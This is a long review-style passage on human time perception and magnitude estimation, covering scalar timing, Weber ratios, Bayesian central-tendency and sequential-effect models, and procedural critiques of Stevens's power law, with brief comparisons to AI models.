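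Sanderson trained people on squares that appeared for 0.4 or 1.6 seconds, then tested each person only once so that a range of test durations could not influence their answers. Three-quarters of those who saw the arithmetic mean, 1.0 second, called it long, while those who saw the geometric mean, 0.8 seconds, were about evenly divided. The pattern was similar with training durations of 0.2 and 3.2 seconds, and of 0.4 and 6.4 seconds. This is good evidence against the arithmetic mean as the midpoint but weaker evidence for the geometric mean, since a fairly small group may also split evenly at a duration slightly above or below its true midpoint. *Human performance on the temporal bisection task* (2010), a meta-analysis of 148 experiments, found several other peculiarities that no earlier model could explain together.

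### How precise people are

Wearden also reports an experiment in which four adults produced intervals of 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and learned after each attempt how long it had lasted. From these results and the 32-second experiment, he put the CV for production without counting at about 0.10 to 0.16. Piras and Coull (2011), in *Implicit, Predictive Timing Draws upon the Same Scalar Representation of Time*, cite a similar figure for discrimination, a Weber fraction of 12–16% for visual durations between 0.15 and 0.9 seconds. For bisection, researchers usually report the Weber ratio, which is the JND divided by the bisection point. *Time estimation in mild Alzheimer's disease patients* gives this ratio for healthy young and older adults, and *Time Changes with the Embodiment of Another's Body Posture* gives it for people judging how long they saw a body posture.

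| Task | Durations | Measure | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production without counting, with feedback | 0.5–1.3 s | CV | 0.11–0.14 |
| Production without counting | 0.5–32 s | CV | 0.14–0.16 |
| Discrimination of visual durations | 0.15–0.9 s | Weber fraction | 0.12–0.16 |
| Bisection, young adults | Under 1 s; over 1 s | Weber ratio | 0.13; 0.10 |
| Bisection, older adults | Under 1 s; over 1 s | Weber ratio | 0.23; 0.13 |
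| Bisection of body postures | 0.4–1.6 s; 2–8 s | Weber ratio | 0.32; 0.29–0.32 |

The Weber ratios for postures are more than twice those for young adults in the other bisection experiment. The posture researchers fitted a logarithmic curve, which they say made their ratios relatively high, so at least part of the gap comes from the analysis. Age also affects the ratios, especially for short durations. A human baseline of 0.10 to 0.16 therefore applies to fairly young people doing particular tasks, with the ratios calculated in particular ways.

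Averages can also hide differences between individuals. The participants in the 32-second experiment were the three experimenters. The group's CV was nearly constant across durations, but one person's rose markedly with duration, another's fell and then rose, and the third's stayed roughly constant.

Still, the scalar pattern appears with stimuli other than tones and flashes. *Temporal Context Influences the Perceived Duration of Everyday Actions* found evidence of it with naturalistic stimuli. In *The explicit judgment of long durations of several minutes in everyday life*, people estimated intervals of 2 to 32 minutes, and their coefficient of variation did not change reliably with duration. People probably don't estimate half an hour just by counting an internal clock's pulses, so the scalar pattern may not require such a count.

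### What counting does

A person who has to produce 10 seconds will usually count to ten. Suppose each one-second count has a CV of 0.14 and the errors are independent. After n counts, the mean is n seconds and the standard deviation is 0.14√n, which gives

CV = 0.14 / √n.

The CV is 0.07 for 4 seconds and 0.035 for 16 seconds. It falls with the square root of duration, as it does for the random pulse counter, because in both cases independent errors partly cancel.

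Wearden tested this explanation by having four people count out 6 seconds, pressing a button at each count. The time between presses had a CV of 0.10 to 0.14, about the same as for short intervals produced without counting. In a separate experiment, 14 people counted through intervals of 2 to 32 seconds, and the CV of the whole interval was always below 0.10 and mostly below 0.05. Counting therefore makes people much more precise over a whole interval without improving their timing of a single second.

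Counting can also make scalar timing disappear from the data. In a 1963 experiment by Treisman, the Weber fraction fell from 0.17 at half a second to 0.07 at 4 and 9 seconds. Wearden suspects that the participants counted the longer intervals, which would explain the fall, but Treisman didn't report whether they did.

People find counting useful for intervals longer than about 1.2 seconds. When they produce a 10-second interval, a CV of 0.14 is typical without counting, while the formula above gives 0.04 with counting. To prevent counting, experimenters keep the durations short, have participants read out digits that appear at irregular times, or test children under about eight, who don't yet count spontaneously. Piras and Coull did not prevent counting in their experiment, so they left their results for 3.0 and 6.2 seconds out of the analysis.

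### Where the scalar pattern breaks down

Almost every study of durations below 100 milliseconds has found proportionally more noise than at longer durations. Wearden and Lejeune attribute this to the switch, which adds some variation when it starts and stops the clock, regardless of how long the clock runs. If this variation has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds and the rest of the noise is 10% of the duration, the CV is about 0.32 at 50 milliseconds and 0.10 at 1 second, even if the clock itself is perfectly scalar.

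Above 100 milliseconds, the evidence for Weber's law is mixed. *Percept of the duration of a vibrotactile stimulus is altered* lists many experiments in which the Weber fraction varied across durations from fractions of a second to a few seconds, although most found it constant from about 0.5 to 2 seconds. Different brain structures may handle durations below and above a second, according to *Brain mechanisms of temporal processing in impulsivity*.

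Harder tests can make people look more precise. In one experiment from Wearden and Lejeune's review, people had to recognise a 600-millisecond standard among durations that differed from it in steps of either 150 or 75 milliseconds. Those given the smaller steps produced steeper response curves. Wearden and Lejeune think this group judged more strictly but had no better clocks. Experimenters can therefore change the precision they measure in people by choosing different test durations.

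Kristofferson tested only himself, over 260 sessions of 300 trials. At first his CV was constant at about 0.05. After long practice, his noise stayed nearly level over a range of durations and then jumped, roughly doubling each time the duration doubled. Wearden and Lejeune suggest that he may have removed other noise and exposed the real units of timing, or may simply have learned to use cues in the procedure.

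Violations of the scalar pattern are most common when people reproduce a duration, produce one without feedback or estimate it in seconds. Comparison and recognition tasks mostly follow the pattern above 100 milliseconds. Reproduction follows it in some experiments, including one where the noise stayed at 11–14% of the duration from 0.2 to 2 seconds, but in others this percentage falls as the duration increases. People also tend to make short intervals too long and long ones too short, a central tendency bias that other psychologists attribute to learning.

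Wearden offered a clock explanation for this bias in reproduction. Suppose a person starts to respond at 60% of the remembered duration, and the response takes 300 milliseconds. They would reproduce a 500-millisecond interval as 600 milliseconds and a 1,000-millisecond interval as 900, even though they remember both perfectly. But the same bias appears in verbal estimates, which involve no timed movement, so this can't be the whole explanation.

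Rounding also distorts verbal estimates. When people estimate durations below about 1.5 seconds in milliseconds, 80–90% or more of their answers can end in "00". Wearden simulated this rounding and found that it made the CV fall with duration even though the simulated clock was scalar. Differences between a person's estimates and a model's may therefore partly reflect differences in rounding.

### Attention, emotion and filled intervals

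Clock theorists explain many distortions by supposing that more or fewer pulses reach the accumulator. They say that an event that attracts attention seems to last longer because attention speeds up the pacemaker. Ciria, López and Lara (2019), in *Perceived Duration*, showed people four repeated stimuli and then a target, and asked whether the target lasted longer or shorter than the others. Targets seemed longer when people attended to them, by about the same amount whether or not people expected their appearance. Theorists explain the effects of emotion similarly, saying that arousal also speeds up the pacemaker. Filled intervals, such as a continuous tone, usually seem longer than empty ones, such as the silence between two clicks, and a faster pacemaker is again a common explanation.

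These explanations can make different predictions. A pacemaker that runs 10% faster adds 0.1 seconds to a 1-second interval and 0.4 seconds to a 4-second interval, whereas a switch that closes 0.05 seconds sooner adds 0.05 seconds to both. In the experiment on body postures, the bisection points for the two postures were 0.91 and 0.98 seconds in the shorter range, and 4.40 and 4.65 seconds in the longer one. The difference grew from 0.07 to 0.25 seconds, which fits a change in the pacemaker's speed better than a change in the switch. But a faster pacemaker is easy to propose after the fact, and the same distortions have other explanations. For example, some psychologists attribute the longer apparent duration of surprising events to the stronger response they produce in the brain.

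### Duration without a clock

Researchers have not found clear evidence of a pacemaker in the brain for intervals of seconds, and scalar timing doesn't require one. Shouval, Hussain Shuler and colleagues (2014), in *What does scalar timing tell us about neural dynamics?*, suppose that a stimulus starts a change in neural activity and that the brain tells the time from how far the activity has risen or fallen. The error in time is then approximately the noise in the activity divided by the activity's rate of change. For this error to grow in proportion to time when the noise is constant, the rate of change must fall as 1/t, so activity must follow a logarithm, as in Fechner's law. If the noise is instead proportional to activity, the curve must be a power function, as in Stevens's law. With noise closer to that of real neurons, Shouval and colleagues obtained the square of a logarithm, and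 simulations using this curve produced scalar timing.

A more radical proposal is that people judge duration by how much change they perceive. Roseboom, Fountas and colleagues (2019), in *Activity in perceptual classification networks as a basis for human subjective time*, built a model of this idea around AlexNet, a neural network trained to label photographs. They showed it video at 30 frames a second and measured how much the activity in four of its layers changed from one frame to the next. Whenever the change in a layer exceeded a threshold, the model added one to that layer's count. The threshold then reset to its maximum and gradually fell until the next count. A final step, trained on the true durations of videos and not on human estimates, converted the four counts into seconds.

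The study compared the model with 55 people who watched the same silent videos, lasting 1 to 64 seconds, and were told not to count. People judged city scenes to be about 6% longer than average and scenes in offices and cafés about 4% shorter. The model put the scenes in the same order but exaggerated the effect, overestimating city scenes by 24%. Its estimates were closer to people's when its input was limited to the part of the picture where each person had looked. Measuring only the differences between pixels did not reproduce the human pattern.

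The model also overestimated short videos, underestimated long ones and produced noise that grew roughly in proportion to duration. The errors on short and long videos are the least impressive of these results, because a conversion trained on unreliable counts tends to give middling answers whatever the counts measure. The effect of scene type is better evidence, since it was already present in most of the counts before they were converted to seconds. The model can easily explain the effect of attention as a lower threshold, which registers more changes and makes a video seem longer. Clock theory makes the same prediction, so the effect of attention doesn't favour either account.

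The model by Roseboom and colleagues still has some clock-like parts, namely accumulators and a threshold that falls at a set rate between counts. But it doesn't count regular ticks, and it draws its estimates from a network built to recognise objects. An AI model could therefore show scalar noise, or judge busy scenes to be longer, without containing anything like a pacemaker.

Brain scans give the proposal some support. In *Trial-by-trial predictions of subjective time from human brain activity*, changes in activity in the visual system predicted whether people would overestimate or underestimate the length of silent videos, while changes in the auditory and touch systems did not. *Brain regions beyond the visual cortex are relevant to subjective time prediction* later found similar links in networks involved in attention and movement. If those links hold up, how long a video seems depends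 only partly on the changes people see in it.

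## The view that biases come from learning the range of stimuli

How long an interval seems also depends on the other intervals in the same session. Suppose the invented listener heard the 2.0-second tone in a session whose tones averaged 1.4 seconds. An estimate weighted two-thirds to the tone and one-third to the session average would be 2/3 × 2.0 + 1/3 × 1.4 = 1.8 seconds, which is the listener's mean answer. Psychologists who hold the learning view think that people combine what they just sensed with what they have learned to expect, and that this is a sensible response to noise. They can explain the underestimate without a distorted sensory scale or a slow clock.

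Karl von Vierordt reported the central tendency bias in reproduced durations in 1868. In 1910, Harry Hollingworth described the same pull toward the middle in estimates of time, weight, force, area and angle, and called it the central tendency of judgement. According to *Magnitude estimation in humans* (Petzschner, 2012), Stevens thought that people compress the range of whichever variable they adjust. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain why people would compress the range.

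The bias also occurs when people judge everyday actions rather than tones and flashes. In *Temporal Context Influences the Perceived Duration of Everyday Actions*, 23 students watched clips of an animated figure drinking, pouring or mixing, then held down a key for as long as the action had lasted. The actions took between 0.8 and 8.9 seconds, and nobody told the students exactly when each one began or ended. They still overestimated the short actions and underestimated the long ones.

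### Why a biased estimate can be more accurate

Imagine a person who has learned that the intervals in an experiment average 800 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 100. This expectation is the prior. The person now experiences an interval and gets an internal measurement of it, m, which is right on average but noisy. Call the prior's mean μ and its standard deviation P, and let N be the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule makes the probability that the true duration is t proportional to

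exp[−(t − μ)² / 2P²] · exp[−(m − t)² / 2N²].

The first factor favours durations near the prior mean, and the second favours durations near the measurement. The product is largest where the two pulls balance:

(m − t) / N² = (t − μ) / P².

Solving for t gives the best estimate,

estimate = w · m + (1 − w) · μ, with w = P² / (P² + N²).

This is a precision-weighted average, precision being 1 divided by the variance. A noisy measurement gets little weight, and so does a vague prior.

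Now suppose the noise is 10% of the duration, consistent with scalar variability. For an interval of 950 milliseconds, N is 95 and w is 10,000 / (10,000 + 9,025) = 0.53. The average estimate is 800 + 0.53 × 150, or about 879 milliseconds. For an interval of 650 milliseconds, N is 65, w is 0.70 and the average estimate is about 695 milliseconds. Both intervals are 150 milliseconds from the mean, but the estimate shifts toward the mean by 71 milliseconds for the long interval and 45 for the short one, because long intervals are harder to measure and the prior therefore gets more weight.

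The mean squared error measures total error as the squared bias plus the variance, or noise. Its square root gives the typical error in milliseconds.

| True interval (ms) | Average estimate (ms) | Bias (ms) | Spread of estimates (ms) | Typical error with the prior (ms) | Typical error without it (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 | 695 | +45 | 46 | 64 | 65 |
| 800 | 800 | 0 | 49 | 49 | 80 |
| 950 | 879 | −71 | 50 | 87 | 95 |

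Without the prior, the person's estimates would be unbiased, but so scattered that over a whole session they would usually be further from the truth. The prior helps most in the middle of the range, where most of the intervals fall. It can make estimates of rare, extreme intervals worse. For a 1,000-millisecond interval, for example, it raises the typical error from 100 to 112 milliseconds.

### The ready-set-go experiment

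Mehrdad Jazayeri and Michael Shadlen tested this reasoning in 2010 with six people. On each trial, a person saw two flashes, "ready" and then "set", and had to reproduce the interval between them by pressing a key that long after "set". The intervals came from one of three ranges, each with 11 equally common values: 494–847, 671–1,023 or 847–1,200 milliseconds. People practised on a range, typically for about 500 trials, before the main sessions on it. A spot turned green when a response was accurate enough, and the experimenters kept adjusting the threshold so that this happened about half the time.

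The ranges overlap, so an interval of 847 milliseconds is the longest in the short range, the middle one in the intermediate range and the shortest in the long range. People's reproductions shifted toward the mean of the range being tested. This bias was stronger in the ranges with longer intervals, as the weighted average predicts.

Jazayeri and Shadlen compared three models of how a person might turn a measurement into an estimate. Suppose the measurement is 900 milliseconds in the short range, where no interval exceeds 847, and the noise is 10%.

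- The maximum-likelihood model ignores the range and picks the duration that makes the measurement most probable, about 891 milliseconds.
- The maximum a posteriori model picks the single most probable duration within the range, 847 milliseconds.
- The Bayes least-squares model takes the average of all the durations in the range, weighted by their probability, which is about 805 milliseconds. This choice minimises the expected squared error.

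Each model had two adjustable values, the noise in measuring the interval and the noise in producing the response. The maximum-likelihood model could not reproduce the central tendency bias. The maximum a posteriori model gave too little bias and too much scatter for all six people. Only the least-squares model matched both the bias and the scatter. When the researchers fitted it to the short and long ranges alone, it described the intermediate range equally well, so its success did not depend on fitting each range separately.

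Jazayeri and Shadlen acknowledged that several Bayesian models could have fitted the average responses alone, so the comparison depended on the variation from trial to trial as well as the bias. They also couldn't rule out that the green spot had influenced how people chose their answers. The experiment tested only six well-practised people, so it is better evidence for what people can do than for how strong the bias is in the general population.

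### Range effects and Stevens's exponent

Petzschner, Glasauer and Stephan (2015) argue in *A Bayesian perspective on magnitude estimation* that one family of models explains central tendency, range effects and sequential effects. They point out that these biases look very similar for loudness, distance and time, which suggests that the senses share a process.

A range effect occurs when the answer to the same stimulus, or the strength of the central tendency bias, changes with the range presented. In the weighted average, this happens because the prior mean moves with the range and because the weight w depends on how large the noise is compared with the spread of the prior. At 10% noise, w is about 0.74 in the middle of Jazayeri and Shadlen's short range and about 0.54 in the middle of the long one. A wider range around the same mean should instead weaken the bias, because the prior becomes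 vaguer.

Range effects can explain disagreements between experiments. Petzschner cites two studies of how well people reproduce a distance they have travelled. In one, people reproduced 10 metres correctly, and in the other they fell 2 metres short. The main difference was the range of distances tested. Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer therefore had 14 people move through a virtual stone desert with a joystick and then repeat the distance. The distances were 1–10, 5–14 or 10–19 metres in separate sessions, and the speed changed between the original movement and the copy so that people could not rely on timing themselves. In other sessions, people reproduced turning angles. For distances that appeared in more than one range, 11 of the 14 people gave reliably different answers depending on the range, and all 14 did so for angles.

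The model they fitted takes its weighted average on a logarithmic scale, which has an interesting consequence for Stevens's law. If d is the stimulus and μ is now the typical stimulus in the session, the estimate satisfies

ln(estimate) = w · ln d + (1 − w) · ln μ,

and undoing the logarithms gives

estimate = μ¹⁻ʷ · dʷ.

This is a power law whose exponent is the weight on the measurement. In the version of the model that updates its prior after every trial, the fitted exponents were 0.66 for distance and 0.67 for angle, so doubling a distance multiplies the reproduction by about 1.58. The exponent here reflects how much people rely on the current measurement, and it should change with the range of stimuli and the noise in the measurement, whereas Stevens would have read it as a property of the sense.

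However, a weight cannot exceed 1, so the prior alone cannot produce Stevens's exponents of 1.45 for heaviness or 3.5 for electric shock. These need further explanation, perhaps in the senses or in how people use numbers. For exponents below 1, a human baseline from a single range of stimuli can't distinguish a compressed sense from a strong prior.

### The influence of the previous trial

In a sequential effect, the current answer depends on earlier stimuli or responses. The students who judged everyday actions gave longer reproductions when their previous one was long. This effect remained after the researchers allowed for gradual drift in how long students were willing to hold the key. The researchers found no additional influence from two trials back.

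Sequential effects help to show how people learn the range. Glasauer and Shi (2022), in *Individual beliefs about temporal continuity explain variation of perceptual biases*, distinguish two simple possibilities. A static observer has already learned the range and averages every measurement with the same fixed prior. This produces a central tendency bias but no sequential effect, since nothing carries over from one trial to the next. An iterative observer uses the last estimate as the prior for the next one:

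estimateᵢ = k · measurementᵢ + (1 − k) · estimateᵢ₋₁.

The last estimate already contains the last measurement with weight k, so that measurement enters the current estimate with weight k(1 − k). Let c be the strength of the central tendency bias, measured as 1 minus the slope of the line relating responses to stimuli. For randomly ordered stimuli, c is 1 − k, and the effect s of the previous stimulus on the current error is

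s = c(1 − c).

The largest possible value is 0.25, when c is 0.5.

Glasauer and Shi tested these predictions on 14 people who watched a yellow disc appear for 0.4 to 1.9 seconds and then held down a key for the same length of time. Each person reproduced 400 durations in random order. The average sequential effect was 0.107, so a previous duration 100 milliseconds longer added about 11 milliseconds to the current response. A static observer would show no effect, while an iterative observer would show one roughly twice as large. Petzschner's distance and angle data also fell between the two predictions.

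Participants also differed considerably from one another. Two had about the same central tendency, 0.42, but their sequential effects were 0.03 and 0.17. Differences in sensory noise can't explain this, because at any noise level a static observer has no sequential effect and an iterative observer follows s = c(1 − c).

Glasauer and Shi therefore proposed a third observer, who assumes that stimuli scatter around a slowly drifting mean and keeps track of both the current stimulus and the mean. An observer who expects little drift behaves almost like the static observer, while one who expects a lot of drift relies more on recent trials.

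### What happens when the order changes

The same 14 people also reproduced the same 400 durations as a random walk, in which each duration was the previous one plus a small random change. An observer who relies on recent trials should be more accurate here, because consecutive durations are similar. Suppose k is 0.6 and the current interval is 1,500 milliseconds. In random order, the previous estimate might average 1,150 milliseconds, which lowers the new estimate to 1,360. In a random walk, the previous estimate might be 1,400, and the new one would be 1,460.

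The central tendency bias shrank substantially in the random walk (Cohen's d = 2.17) but did not disappear. In some people it was no longer distinguishable from zero, while in others it was still clearly visible. The static observer predicts that order makes no difference, and the simple iterative observer predicts that the bias will vanish, so neither model fits these results.

The drifting-mean observer did better. Glasauer and Shi fitted it to each person's responses in random order, then used the same values to predict that person's responses in the random walk. The predicted biases did not differ significantly from the real ones, and the model also predicted that the sequential effect would turn negative on average. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to set those values, but it isn't decisive, because a test on 14 people could miss moderate errors in the predictions.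 When they tested both models on left-out trials from the random-order session, the drifting-mean model predicted better for eight people, while the simpler static model was sufficient for the other six.

The experiment also shows that the bias is not always a sensible strategy. When trials come in random order, the previous trial doesn't help predict the next one, so relying on it makes estimates worse. Most people relied on it anyway, and they seem to have kept the same assumption about the order in both sessions instead of adapting to the actual order. The strategy may work better in everyday life, where conditions tend to change gradually, than in a laboratory.

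Experimenters usually randomise trials to keep order from influencing the results, but randomising increases the central tendency bias. The measured bias therefore depends on both the person and the sequence of trials, and a fair comparison with an AI model would need the same sequence. A model that begins every trial with an empty context has no sequence to learn from, so the lack of a central tendency bias would be weak evidence of how it handles noise.

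### A mechanism that does not calculate probabilities

Bayesian models specify what people should compute, but not how a brain might do it. *Magnitude Estimation with Noisy Integrators Linked by an Adaptive Reference* (Thurley, 2016) offers a mechanism that produces the same biases without an explicit prior. It uses a noisy integrator, a quantity that rises at a steady average rate with random fluctuations.

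While the stimulus lasts, the integrator rises, and its final level is the measurement m. The model then sets a threshold θ by mixing this measurement with the threshold from the previous trial:

θₙ = a · mₙ + (1 − a) · θₙ₋₁.

To reproduce the interval, a second integrator starts from zero and rises until it reaches the threshold. If both integrators rise at the same average rate, the average reproduction of an interval T is

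aT + (1 − a) · (mean of all intervals),

which is the central tendency bias again. The threshold holds a fading record of past trials, so the model also produces sequential effects.

Thurley calculated which value of a gives the smallest total error. With equal rates, and with N² now standing for the average variance of the measurements and P² for the variance of the stimuli, it is

a = 2 − √(1 + N²/P²).

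If N is 80 milliseconds and P is 100 milliseconds, a is about 0.72, compared with a Bayesian weight of 0.61. The threshold is noisy, so it should get less weight than a prior whose mean the observer knows exactly. Both accounts predict that more measurement noise strengthens the bias and a wider range weakens it. Thurley notes that earlier experiments on loudness and distance did find higher power-law exponents with wider ranges.

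The noise in Thurley's model grows with the square root of duration, like that of the random pulse counter, so the model does not produce true scalar variability. Thurley replies that the difference may be hard to detect over a narrow range. The model also predicts that the previous stimulus has an effect of a(1 − a) on the current response, the same formula as for the simple iterative observer, but people's sequential effects in Glasauer and Shi's later data were only about half that size. A version that also tracked a slowly changing mean might fit better.

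### Why the scale itself might be logarithmic

Learning could also shape the sensory scale, over a lifetime or over evolution. The idea of efficient coding is that a limited system should represent common values more finely than rare ones. Suppose a brain can distinguish only a fixed number of levels of some magnitude s. It conveys the most information if it uses every level equally often, so it should pack the levels densely where stimuli are common. The slope of the internal scale F should then be proportional to how common each value is:

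F′(s) ∝ p(s).

In many settings, small magnitudes are more common than large ones. Let p(s) be proportional to 1/s between a smallest value A and a largest value B. Values from 1 to 2 are then as common as values from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8. Adding up the slope from A gives

F(s) = ln(s/A) / ln(B/A),

which is Fechner's logarithm. If the noise on this internal scale has a constant standard deviation σ, the smallest change a person can detect is about

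Δs = σ / F′(s) = σ · ln(B/A) · s.

Everything multiplying s is constant, so Weber's law follows. For example, if 40 equal steps covered durations from 0.1 to 10 seconds, each step would lengthen the duration by about 12%.

This derivation gives a reason for Fechner's scale without assuming that all JNDs feel equally large. However, it depends on the 1/s distribution and on the goal of conveying as much information as possible. A system built to minimise average squared error would use a different code. The argument can also apply to language models, because small numbers are more common than large ones in the text they learn from.

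### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics object that Bayesian models are too flexible. A researcher who can choose the prior, the noise and the rule for picking an answer can fit almost any curve of average bias. A Bayesian observer with an efficient code can even produce estimates that move away from the most common value. Different settings can also give the same curve. For example, a weight of 0.6 on the measurement could come from standard deviations of 100 milliseconds for the prior and 82 for the noise, or from 50 and 41.

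Those two observers' estimates of a single interval would differ in scatter, though, with standard deviations of about 49 and 24 milliseconds. Measuring noise as well as bias therefore removes some of the freedom. Researchers can remove more by changing the range, noise or order and predicting the result in advance, as Glasauer and Shi did with the random walk.

The noise in a person's timing is hard to change, but researchers can compare people who differ in it. *The Temporal Context in Bayesian Models of Interval Timing* (Sadibolova and Terhune, 2022) reviews such comparisons. Expert percussionists, who time intervals very precisely, show less central tendency bias than other musicians and non-musicians. Older adults and people with Parkinson's disease show more, and the bias in Parkinson's grows when patients stop taking their dopamine medication. These results fit the theory, but a simple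 rule linking low dopamine to noisy timing and a strong bias does not explain why the bias also increases in people who have taken amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels.

The prior may also be less general than in the simplest models. Sadibolova and Terhune describe evidence that people first form one prior for all the intervals they meet, learn its mean faster than its spread, and form separate priors when each range is paired with a different movement. In *Context-specific and context-invariant computations of interval timing*, Pourmohammadi and Sanayei (2023) had people reproduce or compare intervals of 0.4 to 1.9 seconds, answering with either a key press or an eye movement. They enrolled 41 people and analysed data from 30. Central tendency appeared in both tasks. With key presses, people reproduced 0.4 seconds as 0.53 on average and 1.9 seconds as 1.56. The average strength of the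 bias did not differ significantly between tasks or types of response, but a Bayesian observer model fitted to one task or type of response could not describe individuals' biases in the other.

In Petzschner's results, by contrast, people who relied heavily on the prior for distances also tended to do so for angles, with a correlation of 0.76. Those two tasks were much more alike, since people used the same joystick in the same virtual desert. A person's central tendency bias may therefore carry over between similar tasks, but not between a key press and an eye movement, or between reproducing an interval and comparing two.

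Petzschner, Maier and Glasauer (2012), in *Combining Symbolic Cues with Sensory Input and Prior Experience*, showed people the word "short" or "long" before each distance. The words changed people's estimates, as they should if people use whatever information they have. One model treated the words as naming two categories, each with its own prior. The other treated each word as an additional, imprecise measurement of the distance. The two models fitted equally well, so the results don't show which way people used the words.

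There is also some doubt about where the bias arises. Recordings of brain activity reviewed by Sadibolova and Terhune suggest that expectations influence timing while an interval is still in progress, which would make the bias partly perceptual. But for judgements of one's direction of movement, *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* attributes most of the bias to how people map what they see onto the available answers, and the rest to priors and efficient coding. The researchers kept the range of directions constant and changed only the range of answers people could give, and estimates spread out as the response range grew.

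## The view that the results depend on the procedure

Psychologists who hold the procedural view doubt that people have a fixed scale from which they can read off a number. They think a person asked how loud a tone seems makes up a scale on the spot from what the experiment offers, such as the reference number, the first tone, the loudest and softest tones so far and the previous answer. If any of these changes, the "law" changes too. The learning view also holds that past stimuli affect the answer, but because they help the person estimate the current stimulus, whereas on the procedural view the person may only be working out which answer fits.

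### Poulton's biases

The psychologist E. C. Poulton used Stevens's own results to argue that the results depend on the procedure. *Population norms of top sensory magnitudes and S. S. Stevens' exponents* (Poulton, 1967) compared 21 of Stevens's exponents with the range of stimuli in each experiment. Exponents tended to be smaller when the range was wider, with a rank correlation of −0.60.

This would happen if people spread much the same range of numbers over whatever they see or hear. If the largest stimulus is r times the smallest, and the largest number is n times the smallest, a power law through both ends has the exponent

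a = log n / log r.

The last column below follows from the other two.

| Sensation | Largest stimulus ÷ smallest | Exponent | Largest number ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1,000,000 | 0.33 | 95 |
| Area | 188 | 0.7 | 39 |
| Length | 28 | 1.0 | 28 |
| Duration | 16 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Heaviness | 10 | 1.45 | 29 |
| Electric shock | 3 | 3.5 | 47 |

The stimulus ranges differ by a factor of more than 300,000, but the ranges of numbers differ by a factor of less than 5. A narrow stimulus range may make a sensation appear to grow steeply, or it may be a result of that steep growth. Nobody can safely give a shock a million times stronger than the weakest one a person can feel, so experimenters have to use a narrow range for a sensation that grows steeply. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to change the range within one sense.

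In *Intensity resolution and subjective magnitude in psychophysical scaling*, Ward, Armstrong and Golestani (1996) had eighteen students judge the loudness of two sets of ten tones on different days. Both sets contained the same six tones, from 61 to 76 decibels. The other four tones extended the narrow set to 55 to 82 decibels and the wide set to 40 to 97. Six students sorted the tones into categories, six rated them with any numbers they liked, and six adjusted a light until its brightness matched the loudness of the tone.

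The researchers fitted exponents to the six shared tones alone, and all 18 students had a smaller exponent in the wide set. For the students who gave numbers, the average fell from 0.48 to 0.32, so doubling the sound pressure multiplied their answer by about 1.25 in the wide set, compared with 1.39 in the other. The exponent also fell for those who adjusted the light, from 1.07 to 0.76, so people's habits with numbers can't be the whole explanation.

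This result is also hard to explain on the learning view. Both sets average 68.5 decibels, so the learning view predicts a larger exponent for the wide set unless that set also made the students' perception of each tone noisier. The students did distinguish the shared tones less well in the wide set. This may be because, as Ward and colleagues discuss, the auditory system turns down its amplification to cope with the loudest tones, in which case part of the range effect would be sensory. The direction of the range effect is also uncertain, because an earlier experiment by Braida and Durlach found that the exponent rose with the range.

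Poulton's list of influences also includes the standard, the first stimulus, the modulus and the set of numbers people use. *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?* (Bernasconi and Seri, 2016) says that the exponent tends to be larger when the standard is near the middle of the range than near either end. Suppose a person's true exponent is 0.5, but their answers are 20% too high for every stimulus above the standard and too low by the same factor for every stimulus below it. With stimuli of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, the fitted exponent is 0.66 if the standard is 4 and 0.55 if it is 1, because a jump in the answers tilts the fitted line more in the middle of the range than at the end.

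In *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents*, Fagot and Pokorny (1989) used a model with this kind of jump. Twelve people judged the loudness of tones and the heaviness of weights against three standards. Once the model allowed for separate errors above and below each standard, the choice of standard had almost no effect on the exponent, so at least some of these biases are regular enough to correct.

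The first stimulus and the modulus affect how much room people have for later answers. Someone who calls the first tone 10 has only nine whole numbers left for softer tones, while someone who calls it 100 has 99. The spacing of the tones also matters if people try to use all their answers about equally often. When most of the tones are soft, these people spread their numbers out at the soft end and crowd them together at the loud end, which bends the curve relating their answers to the tones' intensity.

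### Reversing the scale

If a reference light counts as 10, two dim lights that seem a fifth and a tenth as bright should get a 2 and a 1, and two bright lights that seem five and ten times as bright should get a 50 and a 100. The ratio within each pair is the same, but the answers for the dim lights are 1 apart and those for the bright lights are 50 apart. Mertens, Mertens and Lerche (2021), in *On the difficulty to think in ratios*, suspected that many people think about these distances instead of the ratios. Such people would use the whole range between 0 and 10 for dim lights but hesitate to go far above 10 for bright ones. Their answers would flatten at the top, and Stevens would have interpreted this as compression in vision.

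In the first experiment, 20 people rated the brightness of grey rectangles against a reference set at 10. They did this once on the usual scale and once on a reversed scale, where larger numbers meant darker rectangles and one that looked twice as bright as the reference got a 5. The researchers converted the reversed ratings by dividing 100 by each of them, which turns the 5 into a 20. If people had judged ratios, both scales would have given the same results. Instead, the reversed scale produced more extreme ratings for the brightest rectangles and less extreme ratings for the darkest ones. For both the brightest and the darkest rectangles, ratings were more extreme when people used numbers below 10.

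In the second experiment, 16 people used the standard scale. Another 18 first chose "brighter" or "darker" and then said by how much, always with a number of at least 10, so both "twice as bright" and "twice as dark" became 20. The exponent was 0.44 on the standard scale and 0.55 with the new method. A straight line fitted the new answers better than a power function, but only the power function had to pass through the origin. Without that constraint, the power function fitted better than the line and had an exponent of 0.82. A further 19 people answered the brighter-or-darker question and then used the standard scale. Their exponent was 0.42, so the extra question had not caused the change.

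The third experiment tested redness, for which the exponent is above 1. The new method lowered the exponent from 1.99 to 1.73, so the curve was again closer to a straight line. The exponents are uncertain enough that the difference between methods could be small in both experiments, but the ratings differ much more clearly. The palest red averaged about 0.14 on the standard scale and 3.8 with the new method. The researchers replaced answers of zero with 0.001 so they could take logarithms, and found similar results when they left those answers out.

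### A factorial test

The new method removed only the lopsided scale. People still had to judge ratios, since 20 meant twice as dark. *Further evidence of the invalidity of the magnitude estimation method* (Masin, Weiss and Brancaccio, 2021) also suggests that the difficulty is in the arithmetic, not the ratios.

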